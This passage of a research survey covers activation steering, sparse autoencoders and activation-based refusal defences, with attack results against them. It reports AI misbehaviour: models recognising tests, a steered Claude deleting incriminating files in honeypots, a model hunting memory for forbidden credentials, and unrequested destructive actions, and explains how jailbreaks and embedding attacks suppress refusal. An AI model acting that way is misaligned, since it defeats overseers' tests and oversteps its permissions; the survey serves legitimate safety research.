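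The main reason to doubt the SAE scores is that the feature labels may be wrong. AxBench then penalises the SAE for failing to produce something the feature never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result, since automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss broader ideas. But the test also favoured SAEs in one way, because every concept came from the SAEs' own list.

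### Whether better features close the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. For example, a feature was labelled "baseball" if most of the posts it was active in had that tag and it was active in most of the posts with that tag. They kept up to 50 of the best-matching features per forum and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B at two layers.

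On several forums, the steering scores came close to AxBench's score for LoRA and well above its scores for SAEs and difference-in-means, but prompting still did better. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels, and got scores about as low as those Wu and colleagues had reported. The improvement therefore came from the choice of features and labels, not from another change in the set-up.

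The claim in the paper's full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is harder to accept. Jørgensen and Hansen took the scores for LoRA and difference-in-means from AxBench, which tested those methods on 500 concepts sampled from the feature list. They tested their SAE features only on concepts that the features already matched unusually well. These concepts also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Difference-in-means might have improved just as much, but nobody ran it on the new concepts. The study is good evidence that AxBench's labels lowered SAEs' scores, but much weaker evidence that SAEs are a better source of steering vectors than difference-in-means.

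The selection included a score meant to predict which features would steer well, but removing it made little difference. Features chosen only because they were active on the right posts usually produced the right topic when amplified, which is encouraging for SAEs as a way to understand models. AxBench had found no such benefit from choosing features by how well they detect a concept, and the two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ.

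### SAEs on practical tasks

Some of the people who built Gemma Scope also tested SAEs on a practical safety task. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use them to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

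Instead, a plain linear probe on the activations was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUROC above 0.999. A single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE was discarding some information about harm.

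Smith and colleagues aren't sure what this means for SAEs. Harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't have a single feature for it. Or the model may represent it cleanly and the SAE may have missed it. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave lower priority to basic research on them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats this, so the second release doesn't indicate a change of mind. McDougall and colleagues list several open problems, including finding tasks on which researchers can compare SAEs with simple baselines.

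SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a mistake in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Arditi and colleagues also took their harmless instructions from Alpaca, so a refusal direction computed from their data could include some of this difference. That wouldn't explain why adding the direction causes refusals, but it might contribute to the side effects that Wollschläger and colleagues found when they ablated the direction.

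Even this use may not need an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at exposing accidental patterns and poor data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful, although researchers have mostly judged new designs by how well they trade reconstruction against sparsity.

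### What remains for steering

The obvious way to get a chat model to talk about baseball is to ask it to, and AxBench confirms that this works best. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That is true, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the behaviour.

Wu works on steering methods but argues in *On representation steering* (2025) that steering saves too little memory over prompting to justify the extra engineering, though its defenders often cite its efficiency. A 100-token instruction takes up about 2.4% of the context memory in a 4,096-token conversation, and the share shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

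The case for steering is stronger when a prompt can't reliably control the behaviour. A user can write a message that overrides an instruction never to mention a topic, because both are part of the same text. A vector applied to the activations isn't part of that text. Wu reports that Reference-free Preference Steering, a method that trains the intervention on examples, kept suppressing concepts in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 under attacks that overcame a suppression prompt. In the CAA results for Llama 2 13B Chat, subtracting the refusal vector also worked better than a system prompt against refusing. Safety training teaches a model to resist some instructions, so prompts are least effective against the most firmly trained behaviour. Developers also steer models to make them less aware that they are being tested, a case in which an instruction could itself arouse suspicion.

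These cases are real but fairly narrow, and they don't support the use of SAEs in particular, because the suppression result comes from a trained method and the refusal result comes from an average of paired examples.

Reading activations works much better than changing them. In AxBench's detection task, difference-in-means did slightly better than asking a language model whether the concept was present, and it needs only one dot product per token. Smith and colleagues think developers could already use linear probes like theirs as monitors that need little compute.

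Researchers can also use steering to test what a feature represents. Prompting can't replace it here, because a prompt changes many features at once. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which makes it a poor product but can make it a useful test. A feature labelled "baseball" because it is active on posts about baseball might really respond to American place names or lists of scores, and reading more posts from the same forum may never reveal the mistake. If amplifying the feature makes the model write about baseball in answer to unrelated questions, the label is much more likely to be right. The refusal experiments on thirteen models and Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal use the same reasoning.

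Amplifying O'Brien's philosophy feature made Phi-3 Mini talk about philosophy, but it also made the model say that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Holding a feature far above its normal range can show what that direction does to the output without showing how the model uses it at ordinary strength. To test that, a researcher would also need to remove the feature where it is normally active and check that only the labelled behaviour changes.

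## Defences trained on internal activations

Experiments with the refusal direction showed that a small change inside a chat model is enough to stop it from refusing. From mid-2024, several groups used the same access to weights and activations to make refusal harder to bypass. Some retrained the model, while others kept the weights fixed and changed activations only as the model was answering.

Most of these studies report attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer when someone uses a jailbreak. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero, so the figure means little without measures of how often the model refuses harmless requests and how much ability it loses.

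### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse at the start of its reply. It may leave the computation behind a harmful answer largely intact, so a jailbreak that gets the model past its opening words can get the harmful answer with little further difficulty. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt that computation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They were from Carnegie Mellon University, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Gray Swan AI.

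They kept a frozen copy of each model and trained a small set of added weights in a second copy. The training text came in two sets, one of harmful answers ($x_s$) and one of ordinary conversations ($x_r$), to which they added refusals for Llama 3. With $h_0$ for the frozen model's activations and $h$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0(x_s),\, h(x_s))\big) + c_r\, \lVert h_0(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert$$

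The first term in the loss pushes activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the frozen original model's activations. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, −3) brings this term to zero. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

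The loss pushes harmful activations away from where they were but sets no target for them, so the model may lapse into nonsense instead of politely declining. Llama 3 normally refuses harmful requests, which prevents the activations the training needs to change, so the researchers trained it on harmful answers without the requests that led to them.

The average attack success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3. General ability hardly changed, but Llama 3 refused 6.2% of a set of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Models trained on one category of harm resisted that category well but resisted others less reliably.

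A simpler method did nearly as well as circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to monitor the unmodified model's activations during a reply and stop the reply if the activations looked harmful. They set the classifier's threshold so that over-refusal was about the same as with circuit breakers. Across five test settings on Llama 3, average attack success fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the classifier and to 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks weren't designed to evade the classifier, so this comparison probably overstates its effectiveness.

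### Training against altered activations

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to respond correctly anyway. Searching for new jailbreak prompts at every step is slow. Researchers who have the weights can instead alter the activations directly, which takes much less compute.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a two-step version of this. For each harmful request $x$, they first searched for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that made a harmful answer more likely. They then adjusted the weights $\theta$ to make a refusal more likely with that change in place:

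$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x) + \delta,\ y_{\text{harmful}}\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(x) + \delta^*,\ y_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives the stated reply a high probability, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. An additional penalty kept Llama 3's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original ones. Most of the researchers were in the MATS training programme or at universities, and each training run took less than 12 hours on one data-centre graphics card.

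On Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training combined with a related method that alters the input embeddings cut average attack success over six settings from 19.6% to 1.8%, but also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Ordinary refusal training on the same kind of data cut attack success to 6.0% with no loss on MMLU. Because the two methods were combined, the Llama 3 results can't show how much each contributed.

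*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses the refusal direction instead of searching for $\delta$. All four authors list Meta affiliations, so this wasn't strictly outside research, although two of the three models came from other companies.

They first checked whether jailbreaks weaken activations along the refusal direction. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, four quite different kinds of jailbreak all moved activations in roughly the opposite direction. When they restored the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen similar suppression with one suffix on one small model, so these results are much broader evidence that jailbreaks often work this way.

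During training, Yu and colleagues ablated the direction from harmful requests with probability $p$ and taught the model to refuse anyway:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log P\big(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid h_{-\hat r}(x)\big) - (1-p)\log P\big(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid h(x)\big) - \log P\big(y_{\text{helpful}} \mid h(x')\big)$$

Here $h_{-\hat r}$ is the activation after ablation, and $x'$ is a harmless request. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They wanted the model to recognise harm from other information too. After training, the model runs without ablation.

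The table compares each model before and after training. It can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers used different attacks, requests and graders. General ability is measured by MMLU accuracy, except for circuit breakers, where it is the average score on six benchmarks including MMLU.

| Method | Model | Average attack success | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
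| Circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | 76.7% → 9.8% | 2.0% → 3.4% | 65.4 → 65.4 |
| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | 38.1% → 3.8% | 2.2% → 6.2% | 68.8 → 68.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | 19.6% → 1.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 63.8 → 61.3 |
| Refusal feature training | Llama 3 8B | 21.7% → 8.2% | 2.8% → 2.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Refusal feature training | Mistral 7B | 68.4% → 16.7% | 7.6% → 11.6% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
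| Refusal feature training | Gemma 7B | 43.4% → 10.1% | 10.8% → 11.3% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

Yu and colleagues included 150 XSTest questions in the training data and measured over-refusal on other XSTest questions, so over-refusal on unfamiliar kinds of question could be higher. Some jailbreaks that moved the conversation into another language or an unusual style of English still worked.

They also tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% in the original paper, and another succeeded 9.1% of the time instead of 0.9%. Different requests and graders may explain much of the gap, but the lower figures don't hold in every test.

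Averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak prompt, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time against the undefended model, 9.0% against latent adversarial training and 7.8% against refusal feature training. Refusal feature training was far better only when the test ablated the refusal direction, which is the change it had trained against. Attacks then succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for latent adversarial training. The clearer advantage of refusal feature training is that it needs roughly a tenth of the computation.

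### Activation consistency training in reasoning models

Researchers tested the three methods above, all from 2024, on models that answer without reasoning first. Irpan and colleagues introduced another method in 2025, on Gemma and Gemini. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, at New York University and Clausthal University of Technology, used it on reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026).

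Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version of it. The request itself may share no wording with the disguised version, but both prompts end with the same few chat-template tokens. At those tokens, training pulls the activations for the disguised request towards those that the original model computed for the plain one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\sum_{t \in T} \big\lVert h_\theta(\text{disguised})_{l,t} - h_0(\text{plain})_{l,t} \big\rVert^2$$

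The sums cover every layer $l$ and the shared tokens $T$, of which there are usually about six. A similar term on ordinary requests limits side effects. The researchers don't need to write any refusals, because the original model's activations on the plain request serve as the target. But for the same reason, the loss doesn't train the model to refuse anything the original model would answer when asked plainly.

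Shah and colleagues compared this method with consistency training on outputs, which teaches the model to reproduce its whole response to the plain request, including its reasoning. They trained on only about 100 pairs per model. For the harder test, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations | MMLU, before and after activation training |
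|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9 → 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3 → 75.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9 → 70.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6 → 66.9 |

Activation training was at least as robust as output training on all five models, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. On gpt-oss-20B, it gave no more protection against the adaptive attacker than output training did, despite the larger drop in MMLU. MMLU also can't detect over-refusal, since its questions rarely sound dangerous.

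Activation training seems to affect the decision to refuse before the reasoning begins. When the researchers replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance, the models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output training complied. Inserted reasoning can also change the answers of ordinary reasoning models.

Shah and colleagues also averaged the difference between the activations before and after training, which gave one direction per layer. In the two Qwen models, adding these directions to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting them from the defended model reversed much of the effect. The effects were only partial in the other three models. So in the Qwen models, much of the learned defence is probably a fixed shift towards refusal.

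The same method did worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to redirect the model. The adaptive attacker still succeeded on between 37% and nearly all of the test examples, depending on the model.

### Conditional refusal steering

A developer can also strengthen refusal without retraining by adding a refusal vector while the model runs, but the vector affects harmless requests too. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method to make models that read both images and text answer questions on permitted subjects and refuse the rest. Without a gate (a check on whether to steer), refusals of permitted questions rose from 0% to 97%. With a gate, this fell to 0.5%, and the models still refused 95% of questions on other subjects.

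The best-known gate for text models is conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed at IBM Research and the University of Pennsylvania. It uses a condition vector $c$, which helps recognise a type of request, and a behaviour vector $v$, which causes refusal:

$$h' = h + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

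The projection $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$. In practice, the software runs the check at one fairly early layer and adds $v$ at later ones.

One of Lee's prompts, a harmful one that asks for a story romanticising suicide, shows how the rule works. The numbers here are made up. Let $c = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the threshold $\theta = 0.5$. Suppose the prompt's activation at the early layer is (4, 3), which has length 5. Its dot product with $c$ is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so the cosine is 4.8/5 = 0.96. This is above the threshold, so $f = 1$ and steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation at a later layer. If that activation is (2, 1) and $\alpha v$ is (1, 3), the result is (3, 4), and the model refuses.

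The harmless prompt asks for two countries that use the euro. Suppose its activation is (−3, 4). The dot product is −1.8 + 3.2 = 1.4, so the cosine is 0.28, $f = 0$ and nothing changes. In the actual experiment on Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, the refusal vector alone made the model refuse the euro question. With CAST, the model answered, but it listed the European Union as one of the two countries.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7% in Qwen 1.5 Chat, and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro, a version of Llama 3 with little safety training. The refusal rate for harmless prompts rose by no more than 2.2 percentage points in either model. Developers can also combine conditions or reverse them, for example to make a health assistant refuse every request that isn't about health.

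The condition vector is less meaningful than it sounds. An automatic search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether the gate opens above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opened when the similarity was *below* 0.048. This rule separated the harmful training requests from ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The harmless test prompts also came from Alpaca, so the test didn't measure how the gate handles other harmless requests, such as mathematics problems.

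Later studies found several weaknesses in CAST. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that CAST checks its condition only while the model processes the prompt, so a reply that becomes harmful later wouldn't trigger it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that CAST's all-or-nothing gate often failed to open when used to reduce toxic text, and that CAST lowered the MMLU accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Researchers still use CAST as a baseline, including in *PatchBench* (October 2026), a benchmark of unwanted side effects.

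### Steering that adapts to the request

Newer methods try to adjust the steering more finely. AdaSteer, from 2025, sets the steering strength using two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead learn a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h, \qquad \Delta H_b = 0, \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R$$

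The columns of $H_b$ are activations from harmless prompts, the columns of $H_m$ are activations from harmful ones, and every column of $R$ is the refusal vector. Harmless prompts should therefore get no steering, and harmful ones should get the full vector. To avoid steering harmless prompts, AlphaSteer restricts $\Delta$ to the null space of $H_b$, the directions in which no harmless activation has any component. It then fits $\Delta$ to the harmful activations by regression.

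Suppose every harmless activation has a third coordinate of zero. The null space is then the third axis, and $\Delta$ can respond only to that coordinate. If the refusal vector is (3, 0, 6) and a typical harmful activation is (2, 1, 3), the regression can learn to add (1, 0, 2) for each unit of the third coordinate. The typical harmful activation then gets the whole refusal vector, a harmful activation at (2, 1, 1) gets a third of it, and a harmless one at (5, 4, 0) gets nothing.

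A harmful prompt whose activation also has a third coordinate of zero would get no steering either. Harmless requests are protected only approximately, because across many varied prompts their activations will usually have at least a small component in every direction, and the method has to ignore the smallest ones. This protection also covers only requests that resemble those in $H_b$. Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer resisted jailbreaks better than earlier steering methods and largely preserved general ability.

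Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tried to change what comes with a refusal. They wanted the model to explain the problem and suggest a safe alternative instead of just declining. Their gate averages the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and a refusal vector over all layers, and steering starts if the average is positive. At step $i$ of a reply of up to $T$ tokens, the strengths of the refusal and alternative vectors are

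$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\big(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\big(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\big)$$

The refusal vector starts at a strength of 1.5 and falls to 0.75 a quarter of the way through the reply, while the alternative vector rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The reply should therefore begin as a refusal and become more helpful as it goes on.

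Kwon and colleagues also re-tested CAST and AdaSteer on a wider range of harmless requests:

| Model and method | Harmful requests refused (JailbreakBench) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| with CAST | 100% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| with AdaSteer | 96% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| with ALTSTEER | 92% | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
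| with CAST | 100% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
| with AdaSteer | 71% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| with ALTSTEER | 93% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

CAST's gate opened on many mathematics problems, which largely explains why its GSM8K score collapsed. Kwon and colleagues set the gate using Lee's own search, so this looks like a real weakness in CAST, though more varied harmless examples in the search might reduce it.

ALTSTEER avoided this problem but didn't increase refusals. Its gate also missed about 23% of harmful requests in Llama 3.1. The gate opens only when the model's internal signal already leans towards refusal, so it may be least useful against the jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues studied, which work by weakening that signal.

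### When steering weakens safety

With ALTSTEER, Llama 3.1 offered a safe alternative in 61.1% of its replies to harmful requests, up from 22.4%. But among replies that offered any alternative, the unsafe share rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because many more replies offered an alternative, unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% of all replies to about 13%. These figures don't count harmful replies that offered no alternative, so they don't measure overall safety. In Qwen 2.5, which often suggested alternatives without it, ALTSTEER slightly lowered the share of safe ones.

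The problem was worse with the alternative vector alone, where 24.9% of the alternatives were unsafe. That vector came from contrasting refusals that include an explanation with refusals that don't, which seems harmless to steer towards. Kwon and colleagues had also removed its component along the refusal vector. Ong and colleagues similarly found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusal.

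In an earlier and more extreme case, a happiness vector made Llama 2 13B Chat comply with every harmful request in a test set. Even steering meant to improve safety can reduce it, as AdaSteer did on Qwen 2.5. Anyone who steers a chat model's tone or helpfulness should therefore re-test its refusals, even if the vector seems unrelated to safety.

### Adaptive attacks and control of the weights

A defence often looks strongest in the paper that introduces it, because the attacks tested there weren't designed to defeat it. In July 2024, a month after circuit breakers appeared, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% attack success with a modified attack on the model's input embeddings. The original paper had reported 9.6% for this type of attack on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral.

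Zou and colleagues had already called such attacks unrealistically strong, because they change the input's numerical representation instead of its words. That is a fairly good defence of circuit breakers for a company that only accepts text from its users, but a much weaker one for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can change its embeddings. The result also doesn't show that circuit breakers fail against ordinary jailbreak prompts, on which the original paper reported large improvements.

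Run-time defences such as CAST, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and ALTSTEER leave the weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model can leave the defence out. They therefore can't protect a model after its release, though they can protect a service whose operator wants them, which is how Lee and colleagues present CAST.

Retraining puts the defence in the weights, but this helps only if the original model isn't also available. Meta had already published Llama 3 when outside groups made safer versions of it, so anyone could still use the less protected original. A developer could apply the same training before release, but the defence would still have to survive further fine-tuning, and Shah and colleagues say it is unclear how well theirs would. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 70 works, lists defence against attacks that draw on interpretability research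 as an open problem.

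## Steering inside AI companies and on larger models

Run-time steering suits a company that keeps its weights private, because customers can't switch it off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can read and change the activations of their own closed models, which are almost certainly far larger than the models in most steering papers. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, which mostly describe steering a model to test it before release rather than to defend it afterwards.

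### Persona vectors on Qwen and Llama

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. Arditi had earlier led the research on the refusal direction. Chen and Arditi did the persona vector work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, but demonstrated the method on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rather than on Anthropic's own models.

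Extracting a persona vector requires only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A language model turns the description into instructions that ask for the trait, instructions that ask for its opposite, and questions on which the two should differ. The chat model answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the persona vector $v$ is the difference-in-means between the two sets of answers. The automation is new, as Panickssery and colleagues needed hundreds of prepared questions for most behaviours. But if the instructions for sycophancy also make the replies longer or more cheerful, the vector will include those differences too.

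To monitor a trait, a researcher takes the dot product of $v$ with the model's activations. If the result rises, a prompt or fine-tuning may be pushing the model towards the trait. Subtracting $v$ from the activations while the model runs can then suppress the trait.

Chen and colleagues also added the vector $v$ for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, to try to keep the training from strengthening that trait. Suppose the training examples are somewhat sycophantic, and reproducing them takes a component of 3 along $v$, where the original model has 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply the 3. If the researcher supplies it by steering, training should change the weights much less, and the component should return to about 0 when the steering stops. Yu and colleagues' refusal training also altered activations only during training, but they wanted the weights to compensate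 for the change, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid this.

This protects only against changes along $v$. If the examples can teach sycophancy through some other direction, the weights may still learn it.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can undermine a safety test, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The recognition may appear in the model's writing or only in its activations.

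Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report released with the model in 2025, describes this problem. One test used 100 honeypots, invented situations in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it also wrote that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic's researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this recognition, to test whether it affected Claude's behaviour. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as an AI having a conversation. Turner and colleagues used essentially the same method on GPT-2-XL. The researchers then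 steered Claude away from each vector at every token.

| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, steered | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the honeypots, all 14 vectors reduced how often Claude mentioned a test, but many caused little or no misconduct. Ten random sparse autoencoder features caused none, so the misconduct probably isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

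The control is weaker for the vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers gave the random features the same length as the other sparse autoencoder features but left the prompt-pair vectors at various lengths. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, used a control matched for strength. In one honeypot, a steered Claude deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

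The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, each from 100 prompts. A measured rate of 8% is consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, so the honeypot results aren't enough to show that the steered model behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4. The sabotage test is better evidence of real improvement, because a few percent is far below 40%.

An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering, and some vectors raised its misconduct above Claude Sonnet 4's. This suggests that later training improved its behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. The researchers also ran the earlier version unsteered ten times on each honeypot. The activity of four of the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, even among replies that didn't mention a test. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain some of the good behaviour, but probably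 not much of the variation between runs.

### Why Google DeepMind cites the case

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) uses the Claude experiment as its main example. Neel Nanda, who mentored the refusal-direction project, also discusses the experiment as the first case study in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems, and it recommends trying simple methods before inventing complicated ones. The team notes that the best method in the Claude experiment was a vector from one pair of prompts, despite years of research on sparse autoencoders.

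A simple method was enough here, but the vectors differed in length, so the prompt-pair vector may have worked better partly because it was stronger. Sparse autoencoders were also useful for finding candidates. Anthropic's researchers found the "fake or suspicious content" feature by checking which features had become more active on these tests during training. In separate, longer tests with multiple turns, steering away from that feature was one of two interventions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. This fits Google DeepMind's view that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering something unexpected than for studying something already identified.

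Google DeepMind also describes Claude as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the tests. Anthropic says the results can be explained without strategic deception, since recognising a test might prompt the model to apply its principles. Steering can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict worse behaviour when steering weakens the model's recognition of the test.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

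By 2026, Anthropic was also using steering to investigate misbehaviour it had seen in practice. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview examines destructive actions during programming work, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database to answer a question. Researchers took real internal transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue them under different steering vectors.

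Vectors for peaceful and relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism. Anthropic found the positive-emotion result somewhat unexpected, but it resembles the effect of Zou and colleagues' happiness vector on refusals in Llama 2 13B Chat. The behaviours are different and the mechanisms may be too, but this is a fairly striking case of a pattern from a small open-weight model reappearing in a frontier one.

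The researchers also found that, in unsteered transcripts, positive-emotion vectors were more active and caution-related vectors less active before destructive actions than before similar points where the model stopped to think. This makes it less likely that steering had produced a state that never occurs in normal use. In separate work on emotion vectors, Anthropic measured a Claude model's preferences among 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping with fraud. Steering with a positive emotion while the model read an option made it prefer that option more.

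In another experiment, Anthropic studied a case where Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" seemed relevant. Subtracting it made the model do the task by ordinary means, but adding it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. In some other situations, adding a moderate amount of such a feature increased misconduct, while adding more suppressed it. Testing only one strength could therefore mislead a researcher about whether the feature causes or prevents misconduct. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it.

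Steering was less helpful for explaining how training had produced the misbehaviour. A feature's effect often changed during training, so the researchers couldn't attribute a change in behaviour to the feature becoming more or less active. In some cases, they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

### What runs in production

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Jack Lindsey, who also co-wrote the persona vectors paper, says one cause is that written reasoning is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6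 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It uses two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version $\hat{h}$ close to the original:

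$$\text{description} = \mathrm{AV}(h), \qquad \hat{h} = \mathrm{AR}(\text{description}), \qquad \text{error} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

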